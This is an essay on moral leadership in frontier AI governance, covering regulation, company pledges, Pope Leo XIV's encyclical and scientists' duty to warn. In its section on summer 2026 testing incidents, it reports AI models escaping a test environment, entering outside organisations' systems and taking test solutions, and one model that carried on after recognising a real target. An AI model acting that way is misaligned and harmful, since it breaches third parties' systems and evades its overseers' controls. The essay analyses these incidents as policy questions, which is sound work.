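# Moral leadership in AI policy: scientists, company promises and the regulation of frontier AI

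## Frontier AI and who governs it

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), moral leadership means getting others to act on an ethical standard through argument, example or office, rather than by force or payment alone. People who want firmer control over the most capable AI systems often call for such leadership from the scientists who build or study the systems, the executives who run the companies, governments and sometimes churches. The debate intensified in the autumn of 2026, after two leading companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computers during tests. By then some legislatures had passed binding rules for such companies, but much of the restraint on them still came from their own promises.

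### What counts as frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write software, draft a contract or search the web, whereas older AI products did a single job, such as spotting fraud.

Today's frontier model will soon be an ordinary one, which makes the term hard to use in law, because a company has to be able to tell whether a rule covers it. Legislators have therefore looked for something to measure. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Two Chinese ministries proposed export controls in October 2026 that use the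 same figure, but only as one of three alternative tests. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, a model would qualify if it has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or appears in the top ten of a domestic or international leaderboard.

These are all imperfect proxies for whether a model is at the frontier. A computing threshold leaves little room for dispute because developers know how much computing they used, but a fixed number becomes outdated as engineers learn to get the same ability from less. A ranking keeps up with the frontier, but it lets whoever compiles the leaderboard decide which models count.

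Roughly five companies develop frontier AI, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's policy proposals. The American companies mentioned most often are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Chinese companies tend to publish their models' weights, the trained parameters, so that others can build on them. Chinese start-ups significantly narrowed the gap with the US leaders over the summer of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. A developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded its weights, so its promises about how people will use that model are less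 reliable.

### Statutes, orders, standards and promises

A statute, a law passed by a legislature, binds every company it covers, whether or not the company agrees, and usually carries a penalty. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin.

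A regulator's order is narrower. An official body uses its statutory powers to tell a particular company to do something, which may be only to hand over documents. On 24 August 2026 the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, remarks in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the "Simple request for information" was not as simple as its title suggested. Providers whose models fall into the Act's "systemic risk" class got extra questions. Refusing a request can itself bring a fine, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when the powers took effect.

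A technical standard is a written specification for building, testing or documenting something, usually drafted by a committee of engineers. It isn't binding on its own, but a law can give it legal effect. For example, a company that follows one of the EU's "harmonised" standards can presume that it has met the matching legal requirement. Delays in producing standards can also delay the law. Legal 500 notes that EU legislators cited the late arrival of the harmonised standards among their reasons for postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit assessment, until December 2027.

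A company promise, or voluntary commitment, is a public pledge that no statute requires. For example, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Anthropic's 2026 statement that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The promise may be sincere, and it may change what the company does. But Anthropic decides when safety and speed are in tension, and the promise gives no outsider the power to fine it for deciding badly. Although President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies on 29 September 2026, it is also a voluntary commitment.

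American executive orders direct federal agencies, and how far they can reach beyond that is still disputed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that for a year the main federal attempts to override state AI laws came from an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The lawsuits against Colorado's AI law did not settle the matter, because the state rewrote the law before any court could rule.

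### The testing incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they took the solutions to the test. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems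 of three outside organisations. Anthropic and an outside testing firm had misunderstood each other about the set-up, so the test machines had a live internet connection although the models had been told there was none. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspect records, and published its account on 30 July.

News coverage tended to conflate the two cases. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, introduced the second as following the first by days, and by September Huamani was writing that both companies' models had "broken out of testing environments". That description fits OpenAI's account, but Anthropic's models used access that people had left open. Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what its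 makers intend). The false belief about the internet connection explains much of the models' conduct, but not all of it. In four runs against one organisation, an older model recognised that the system it was attacking was real and carried on. In a separate incident, Anthropic's newest model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, but the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had noticed nothing, and presumably would not have if Anthropic had not looked. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, former Pentagon AI official Gregory Allen says that Anthropic found these cases because it searched for them, and that nobody knows how common they are. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre,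 told the same reporters that a mainstream cybersecurity firm with similar lapses could face lawsuits and possibly action by regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own outside reviewers, and both turned to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Both also voluntarily paused some of their testing.

### Where the rules stood in December 2026

The European Union had gone furthest. Its duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, with a voluntary code of practice as one way to meet them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes the Commission's powers, in force since 2 August 2026, to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines. The US federal government had no comprehensive AI statute, only a June executive order built around voluntary checks before release, the Accord,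 and the unfinished FRONTIER Act. American states had moved first. California's SB 53 was in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share its core requirements. The United Kingdom had no dedicated frontier AI statute and relied on its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models in partnership with the companies. China already had strict content controls and a licensing regime. The South Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* that China's state planning agency announced on 3 November that it was speeding up legislation to cover AI from development to use.

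The American entry was the one most likely to change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in frontier safety rules in both parties, but treats the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while a Republican is president.

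The argument in Washington was less about whether to regulate AI than about which level of government should do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked for one national standard, arguing that conflicting state rules fall hardest on small firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal that would hold the states back for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Khan worries that if Congress preempts state law before federal officials have working methods for testing models, there will be a period with neither. For some of the gravest risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control, there is no agreed method of measurement.

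### Who speaks in the debate

Researchers inside the companies see unreleased models and know how decisions get made. Some have gone public with warnings, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Anthropic researchers' fears had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were preparing for some of the same dangers.

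Academic scientists usually lack that inside view, but most do not draw a salary from the firms they assess. People disagree about who is fit to do the assessing. *Who's in charge here?* (Simon, 2026) reports on a Harvard discussion in which Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, warned against allowing only a fixed set of organisations to evaluate models, since members of the public might find things the experts miss. Jeff Dunn of the Digital Trust Council, on the same panel, called an evaluation "just a marketing stunt" if nobody has validated or audited it.

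Executives ask for regulation as well as resisting it. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that a federal centre evaluate frontier models before release. Khan points out that under this plan the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could stop or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, so their leaders' statements about safety also reach future investors.

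Officials hold the legal powers, but Khan finds that the United States government lacks the model access, testing methods and specialist staff needed to evaluate frontier models, so it depends on the companies it would regulate. Campaigners apply pressure from outside. EPIC defends state laws, and the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants compulsory incident reports and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Religious bodies lack technical expertise and cannot impose fines, but they have large audiences and have long taught ethics. Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, to AI in May 2026.

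All of these people can appeal to conscience, but only the officials can compel companies to act. Regulation, when it works, binds companies that would rather not comply and gives someone outside them the right to check whether they do. What are people asking for when they call for moral leadership, and can it replace regulation?

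## Four meanings of "moral leadership"

A couple of days after Pope Leo XIV published his encyclical on AI in May 2026, the American technology entrepreneur Eli Pariser told the Vatican's news service that "the world is deeply in need of moral leadership" on AI (Vatican News, *Tech expert*, 2026). Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for services that use algorithms to select what each person sees, and now co-directs New Public, a non-profit that works on digital public spaces. He complained that the AI race and the money have so frenzied the people leading AI that they spend too little time on ethical questions.

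He did not say what moral leadership would consist of, but he seems to have had two things in mind. One was drawing attention to the issues. He praised the encyclical for getting people to think, and said that in the week it came out it was one of the main topics of conversation in every technological space he took part in. The other was changing incentives. He said that whether a chatbot works for its user or for somebody else depends on incentives, and that society has to decide how to structure them. Getting engineers to discuss an encyclical is a very different job from changing how their employers make money, and the same person may not be able to do both.

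At an earlier Vatican forum, Max Tegmark had also asked the Church for "clear moral leadership," according to McLellan's *AI ethics at the Vatican*. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. He was more specific than Pariser and wanted the Church to argue for a pause in developing AI that surpasses human abilities, at least until someone works out how to control it.

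### Voice, example, office and witness

People in the AI debate use the phrase for at least four activities, and each can succeed or fail in its own way.

One meaning is speaking with moral authority from outside the industry, when someone whose ethical judgement others take seriously tells the industry or the public what ought to happen. Leo XIV is the usual example. Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame, called him "one of the only coherent moral voices on the global stage" in The Dialog's *Pope Leo XIV calls for human dignity to remain central*. His Church has 1.4 billion members, according to Georgetown University, but no direct regulatory power over AI (Duffy and Lamb, 2025, *Pope Leo calls for an ethical AI framework*). He therefore leads only if engineers, legislators or voters go beyond applauding him and do something they would not otherwise have done.

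Supporters of the Pope's effort look to the precedent of *Rerum novarum*, the 1891 encyclical on industrial labour by Leo XIII, whose name the present pope chose to echo. Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?* credits it with helping to inspire reforms such as child labour laws over the following decades. Changes in laws and working lives are the right sort of test of influence, but the test is hard to apply because trade unions and political parties were pressing for many of the same reforms. Decades are also a long time for a technology that changes every few months. The Vatican's earlier effort on AI, the 2020 Rome Call for AI Ethics, got a quicker response, with IBM, Microsoft and Qualcomm among those that signed and agreed to abide by its principles. Their signatures are some evidence of influence, but better evidence would be a product that one of them built differently,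 or declined to build, because it had signed.

Leading by example means giving something up in the hope that others will follow. A company might delay a model or turn down a customer. Anthropic insisted on limits to military use of its models, covering autonomous targeting and domestic surveillance, and clashed with the Trump administration as a result, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic co-founder calls outside scrutiny essential to check powerful tech firms* (2026). This counts as successful leadership only if the company gave up something it could have had and at least one other company followed, as advocates of a "race to the top" predict. If a rival simply takes the contract, the company may have behaved well, but it has not succeeded in leading others.

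An official can also use public office to set rules. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027. This kind of leadership succeeds when the rules are adopted, companies follow them and people are safer as a result. A badly designed rule may not make anyone safer, even if every company follows it.

The last meaning is bearing witness through personal sacrifice, as when a researcher such as Jacob Coxon resigns and tells the public why. The sacrifice makes the warning more persuasive, because few people give up a good job for a belief they don't hold. But it is much weaker evidence that the researcher is right than that they are sincere, since sincere people often make mistakes about risk. Ideally, somebody with access to the company's records would investigate and establish whether the warning was correct.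 A bad result would be that nobody investigates and the company has lost one of its more worried employees.

### Expertise, power and good management

Moral expertise, a better-than-ordinary ability to judge what is right, is a separate quality. A careful ethicist whom nobody reads may have a great deal of it without leading anyone. A researcher who resigns over a concealed danger may not need much, because ordinary judgement is enough to see that people should hear about dangers to them. Leo claims some expertise of this kind. The Pillar's *Pope Leo* reports that, when presenting the encyclical, he said the Church has no technical answers and does not want to displace those with expertise, but brings "a wisdom concerning the human".

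Tegmark's request shows how easily people confuse expertise with authority. He came to the Vatican with a policy already worked out and asked the Church to advocate it, so he wanted its public standing more than its judgement. He made a similar appeal in October 2026, saying that with strong moral leadership the Vatican could help to steer AI onto a better path, according to 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*. Campaigners on every subject seek well-known allies, and there is nothing improper in this. But the Church's support for a conclusion about AI gives others some further reason to believe it only if the Church reached that conclusion by its own reasoning, rather than repeating what campaigners told it.

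Power is the ability to get people to act whether or not they agree. A government with a parliamentary majority has it, and so does a company that decides who may use its model. Moral leadership can go together with power, as when a minister argues for a law and then passes it. It can also exist with almost no power, as it can for a pope or a former employee.

Management researchers have a narrower idea called ethical leadership. The standard definition comes from *Ethical Leadership*, a 2005 paper by Michael Brown, Linda Treviño and David Harrison. They define an ethical leader as someone who behaves appropriately in personal actions and relationships, and who promotes the same conduct among followers through conversation, rewards and discipline, and their own decision-making. They also developed a ten-item questionnaire on which employees rate their supervisors. The underlying theory is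 that people learn how to behave by watching those above them.

That definition works well enough inside a firm but transfers badly to AI policy. The Pope doesn't supervise engineers and can't discipline them, and a researcher who resigns has left the hierarchy. Brown and colleagues also deliberately left "appropriate" vague, because norms differ between workplaces. Staff could therefore give an AI executive excellent ratings for fairness and honesty while the company imposed risks on people who had no say in them. The policy debate is mostly about whether companies should take those risks.

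### What *Magnifica humanitas* argues

The encyclical that Pariser praised is the most developed example of an outsider addressing the industry. In *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) says he is not offering a comprehensive treatment of AI (paragraph 97) and warns that any statement about it may soon be out of date (98). His argument begins with the observation that companies, rather than states, often control the platforms, data and computing power of the digital world. He thinks that power concentrated in this way tends to become opaque and to escape public oversight (95). He connects this with what Pope Francis called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit alone settle personal, social and economic decisions (92).

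He then denies that AI is morally neutral and that everything depends on its use (104). Leo argues that every tool already contains choices about what to measure, what to ignore and what to optimise. With software that decides who gets a loan, one of the uses he worries about (102), somebody chose which facts about an applicant would count and whether a refused applicant could appeal. If those choices treat some people as worth less, they are wrong even when a bank uses the software exactly as the designer intended. He therefore wants responsibility defined at every stage, from design to use, so that someone has to justify each decision and put right any harm (105).

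He then writes that appealing to ethics in the abstract is not enough, and he asks for strong laws, independent overseers, informed users, and politicians who do not leave the job to others (106). The encyclical therefore does not support relying on the conscience of executives. He also defends going more slowly at times, as a way of caring for people and not as opposition to progress.

Leo's treatment of alignment is probably the most original part. He uses the word in its more ambitious sense, giving a model human values, and asks whose values these would be. If a company fully succeeded in building a model that was moral by its own standards, hundreds of millions of people would take advice from a system that carries one company's moral outlook, mostly without noticing. He concludes that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few" (107), and asks for open discussion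 of the ethical frameworks that companies build in.

Leo's call for "disarming" AI (110) made the headlines. He means freeing AI from a mentality of armed competition, which he finds in business and the pursuit of knowledge as well as in the military. He also means discrediting the assumption that technical power gives anyone a right to govern, and breaking monopolistic control. He does not mean giving up the technology. At the launch, Leo XIV (2026) said he had deliberately chosen a strong word to attract attention and awaken consciences, and he compared the task with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament.

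The nuclear comparison is helpful only up to a point. Inspectors can check compliance with a nuclear treaty by counting warheads, but they can't measure a mentality that way. Nuclear controls also work by keeping dangerous material away from almost everyone, whereas Leo wants AI to be "welcoming and accessible" (110) and asks for universal access to the technology (109). Safety and universal access are easy to reconcile for a translation program, but they may conflict for a model that can break into computer systems, since criminals would have access too. Leo probably means that everyone should share in the benefits and have a say in the decisions, not that anyone who asks should get the most dangerous systems, but paragraph 110 doesn't settle how to choose when openness and safety conflict.

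He would presumably answer that this is for others to work out. Daniel Daly, who directs a Catholic centre for theology and health care ethics, told The Dialog that, apart from some pointed language on modern warfare, the Pope "offers no ready-made solutions". Leo does tell developers directly that they bear a particular ethical and spiritual responsibility, because every design choice reflects a vision of humanity (111).

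### Olah's argument from incentives

One developer was sitting beside him at the launch. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads a team that studies what happens inside AI models, and he used his speech to explain why companies like his need people such as the Pope. The argument in Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas*, runs roughly as follows:

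1. Every frontier AI company, Anthropic included, works under incentives and constraints that can conflict with doing the right thing.
2. Good intentions, however sincere, do not free anyone from the influence of those incentives.
3. People outside the incentives can see, or are willing to say, things that insiders can't or won't.
4. So if AI is to go well, there must be such people, and they must speak up.

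Olah states the first two premises outright. He mostly takes the third for granted, though he ends by speaking of "those who can see what we, from inside, cannot".

The first premise is hard to dispute. The incentives he lists are the need to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition. Pariser made much the same charge from outside, but it is more credible from a co-founder who has something to lose by making it. The claim is also quite modest, since incentives that "can sometimes conflict" with doing right can at other times favour it, as when a company that sells to businesses would lose customers if its model misbehaved. Outsiders therefore have reason not to assume that all is well, but they can't infer from the premise how often things go wrong.

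A defender of the companies could answer the second premise with Anthropic's own record. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought it was moving too fast without thorough testing, and the company later kept its limits on military use under pressure from a president. So people do sometimes act against their incentives. Olah's claim that incentives always influence people allows for this. By his account, the founders who left OpenAI now run a company under the same sort of pressure. The premise matters because nobody can easily tell which decisions the incentives have distorted. A manager who has talked herself into an early release will usually feel that she has weighed the evidence and found it reassuring.

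The premise applies to Olah's speech too. A company benefits when its co-founder appears with the Pope and asks for criticism. Reuters asked Olah why he was the only representative of a large technology company at the event. He replied that the Vatican had made the choice, and added that he had spent his career on AI safety and had engaged with more than 15 religions. None of this makes his argument wrong, but it does raise a problem for the critics, who may start to value the invitation. Leo called the exchange with the companies a great sign of hope. Critics who want a lasting relationship with the companies have some reason to soften their criticism.

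The third premise needs the most support, and the obvious objection is that outsiders don't know enough. Two of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered in the testing incidents of summer 2026 noticed nothing until the company told them. A bishop or philosopher could not have discovered this through moral reflection. Leo also writes that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain" (99). Olah, an insider, was more cautious. He told the audience at the launch that his team keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and unease, meaning roughly that they do a similar job in the model, and that he doesn't know what this means. Leo may well be right that the models feel nothing, but his moral standing gives him no special knowledge of whether they do.

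Ignorance matters less when the question is what a model should be for. Olah argued separately that AI raises questions that are by nature bigger than computer science, because somebody has to choose a model's character and how it should treat people. In Pariser's example, a chatbot can respond to a lonely person by offering to be a friend or by suggesting local groups to join. Engineers can build either chatbot, but knowing how neural networks work doesn't help much in deciding which is better. Facts still matter, because if the aim is to make people less lonely, somebody has to find out which chatbot does that.

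A second objection is that outsiders have interests of their own. Olah asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", and it is doubtful that any exist. The Church wants a hearing in public life and has doctrines about the human person to defend. Campaign groups depend on donors. Governments want growth. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports a September speech in which Burnham called AI the key to economic development. For Olah's purposes it may be enough that outsiders are free of the companies' incentives, provided that their interests differ from the companies' and from one another's, so that their mistakes don't all fall on the same side. He asked for several sorts of critic, including scholars, civil society and governments. Olah's argument is weakest where interests coincide. A government that wants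 its national companies to win a technological race is under the same geopolitical pressure that Olah listed among his own.

Another objection is that the pope, whom cardinals elect, has no public mandate to supervise AI. His own line about morality "determined by a few" could apply to a small group of clerics and philosophers as well as to engineers. Leo anticipates some of this, since he wants communities and intermediary organisations to contribute to oversight (108) and disclaims the last word on many specific questions. More importantly, a person needs a mandate to decide for others but not to criticise. The objection would be serious if Olah had proposed letting religious leaders approve or block models, but he asked them to tell the companies when they are failing.

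But that modesty exposes a gap in the argument. If incentives influence even sincere people, they will also influence how those people respond to critics. An executive under commercial pressure can listen carefully to a warning, agree that warnings are valuable, and still find honest-seeming reasons why this one doesn't apply to next month's release. The second premise therefore supports giving somebody outside the company the right to inspect it and, if necessary, stop it. Olah named governments among those who should push events in a better direction, but he did not ask for any particular power over his company. Leo had come closer to doing so in paragraph 106, when he asked for law and independent oversight.

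### Known principles, missing institutions

Five months later Leo made this his main point. On 30 October 2026 he received participants in a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, had organised with Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, attended with Tegmark, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. Russell warned the meeting that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and admit that success could well kill everyone on Earth.

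In his address *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) said that the future of AI is not predetermined, so people are responsible for guiding its applications and sometimes for refusing them. He described machines as tools, not persons, and said that giving them legal personhood could leave an injured person to confront "a faceless entity" (English wording from Arab News, *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*). He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective human control, and urged the states due to meet in Geneva that November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He also said that the benefits of AI should reach those who most need them.

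His last consideration, which he thought perhaps the most urgent, was that people already know many of the ethical principles that should guide AI but lack institutions, especially international ones, that can put them into practice. He wanted shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people could examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm, according to Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race*.

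If Leo is right, another statement of principle adds little, even if it comes from him. But people who share "many of the principles" still disagree about a lot. Almost everyone in the debate accepts human dignity and the common good, but they disagree about how these apply to particular cases. Leo himself mentioned proposals to give AI systems rights, which he rejects. No principle on his list determines how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable in return for faster medical research. An institution with authority over AI companies would have to answer such questions in its first year, so it would have to do moral reasoning as well as apply existing principles.

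The Vatican has not decided its own role in building such institutions. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who chairs its commission on AI, told the October meeting that he wanted to move from words and ideas to possible policies and concrete actions. According to Vatican News' *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana*, he asked "Who should do what?" and how the Church could serve as a guide.

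### The Manchester Compact

Burnham has an answer to Czerny's first question. In September 2026 he said that the fundamental decisions about AI were too important to leave to chance and that elected governments should take them. On 30 November he described to a parliamentary committee the compact he wanted other governments to agree to. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. And AI should serve the public, for example in science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

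A letter from Britain's AI Security Institute supported him. The institute was highly uncertain, but believed that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

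The compact is still a proposal. Burnham hopes to secure agreement at a leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, but he has conceded that the world can't wait that long to act. His model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 set up small working groups to agree principles that each country would then implement. This approach leaves national legislatures to make the principles binding. If leaders agree on four sentences at the summit but no country changes its law, the compact will have failed.

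Burnham's position is also closer to the Pope's than his title suggests. A prime minister can put a bill before Parliament, but he cannot legislate for the United States or China, where the largest developers are, so in the G20 he has to persuade. Even with the companies, his approach in November was to ask them to be transparent and to offer them the institute's help with evaluation. He was using his office mainly as a platform. The leadership that only an official could provide would come later, through a domestic statute or international commitments that other governments enforce.

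### The official who wants votes

Suppose an official does pass such a statute. It requires independent testing of frontier models, the experts think it sound, and it works. The official has no particular view about AI but has read the polls. Such an official is easy to imagine, since AI had weighed heavily with American voters in the November midterms, and Burnham called it "unbelievable" how fast the issue had grown in prominence since he took office in July. Has this official shown moral leadership?

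Immanuel Kant discussed a similar case in 1785. A shopkeeper charges every customer the same fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The customers get what they are owed, but Kant denied that the act had moral worth because the shopkeeper acted from self-interest rather than duty. By that standard, the official has done the right thing but has not shown moral leadership.

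This seems too harsh for politics. Moral leadership, as people use the phrase here, means getting others to act on an ethical standard, and the official has got several powerful companies to do so. The law protects people just as well as it would if the official's motives were purely moral. Responding to voters is also part of an elected official's job. Burnham's case for letting elected governments decide about AI depends on it, because a government that ignored the public would have no better claim to decide than a company.

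Motive does help predict what happens next. An official who wants votes will put effort into the parts of a law that voters notice, may neglect the inspectors' budget, and may change position when the polls change. A statute reduces these risks because it stays in force until somebody repeals it, whatever its author's motive. A company's self-restraint has no such backing, so outsiders have more reason to ask about the company's motive.

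The case also leaves out the voters, who presumably had reasons for wanting the law. If they were just annoyed about their electricity bills, the law may have been a useful coincidence that involved no moral leadership. If a pope, a campaigner or a researcher who had resigned convinced them that companies should not impose such risks on other people, most of the moral leadership came from that person. In either case, the official deserves credit for writing a good law.

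## Why scientists are said to have a special duty to speak

On 30 August 1945, just over three weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. According to SNAC's *Association of Los Alamos Scientists*, a guide to the group's papers, they declared that "by virtue of their special knowledge" they had "special political and social responsibilities" beyond those of other citizens, at least in certain spheres. People now say much the same about AI researchers, some of whom have signed open letters or resigned to warn the public. On this view, a scientist who keeps quiet about a danger does something worse than an ordinary citizen who does the same. There are at least three arguments for this view, and they don't all apply to the same scientists.

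### Knowledge, causation and role

The Los Alamos scientists relied on an argument from knowledge:

1. Anyone who knows of a serious danger to other people, which those people cannot see for themselves, ought to warn them if the cost of doing so is reasonable.
2. Scientists who work on a new technology often see its dangers before anyone else does.
3. So those scientists ought to warn the people in danger.

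Everyone has this duty to warn. A hiker who finds that a flood has carried away a bridge should stop the next car, whether or not the hiker is an engineer. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), the philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes general responsibilities, which all people share, from role responsibilities, which come with a particular position. She counts avoiding recklessness and negligence among the general responsibilities, and denies that becoming a scientist excuses anyone from them. In her terms, the argument from knowledge rests on a general responsibility that scientists are unusually well placed to meet. The argument also applies to people who aren't scientists, such as a company lawyer who learns of a danger from a memo.

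The weak point in the argument that scientists have a special duty to speak is their knowledge, because understanding how a technology works is different from understanding what people will do about it. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing findings on nuclear fission, and some journals did hold papers back. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on precedents for governing AI, reports that the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that fission papers were disappearing from the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a real possibility, and pressed Moscow harder to act. Szilard was a leading expert on chain reactions, but he did not foresee how readers would interpret the missing papers.

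The essay concludes that scientists have never been good at predicting the social and political effects of their inventions. This limits what they should claim to know, but they still have a duty to warn. For example, a chemist who finds poison in a town's water doesn't have to predict how residents will react before telling them.

The argument from causation applies to fewer people:

1. Someone who helps to create a danger has a stronger duty to reduce it than a bystander has.
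2. Some scientists helped to create the dangers of nuclear weapons, and others are helping to create those of AI.
3. Telling people what they know is often one of the few ways in which these scientists can reduce the danger.
4. So they have a stronger duty to speak than other people who know just as much.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, believed he had such a duty. Von Hippel (2025) writes in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* that Sakharov estimated how many cancers and genetic defects radioactive carbon from bomb tests would cause over thousands of years, and accepted responsibility for them. He pleaded with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev for fewer high-yield tests, and became a dissident after Khrushchev ignored him.

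Few AI researchers have contributed as much to a single system as Sakharov did. Thousands of people invented the methods, wrote the software, designed the chips and prepared the data behind any frontier model, and without any one of them the model would probably have turned out much the same. But sharing the work doesn't seem to divide the responsibility into parts too small to require anything. If ten people push a car onto a railway line, each of them has a full duty to warn the train driver. A person's responsibility depends more on how close they were to the danger and how much of it they could foresee than on how many others took part. A mathematician whose old theorem is used in a language model has little to answer for, whereas the person who led the training run or approved the safety tests has a good deal. The argument from causation therefore applies mainly to a fairly small group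 of senior people, who unfortunately also have the strongest motives for believing that what they built is safe.

The argument from role treats science as a public trust:

1. Society gives scientists money, freedom to choose their questions and an unusual degree of belief, and expects to benefit in return.
2. People who accept a position of trust take on duties to those who trust them.
3. The public relies on scientists to report dangers that it cannot detect for itself.
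4. So speaking about such dangers is part of a scientist's job.

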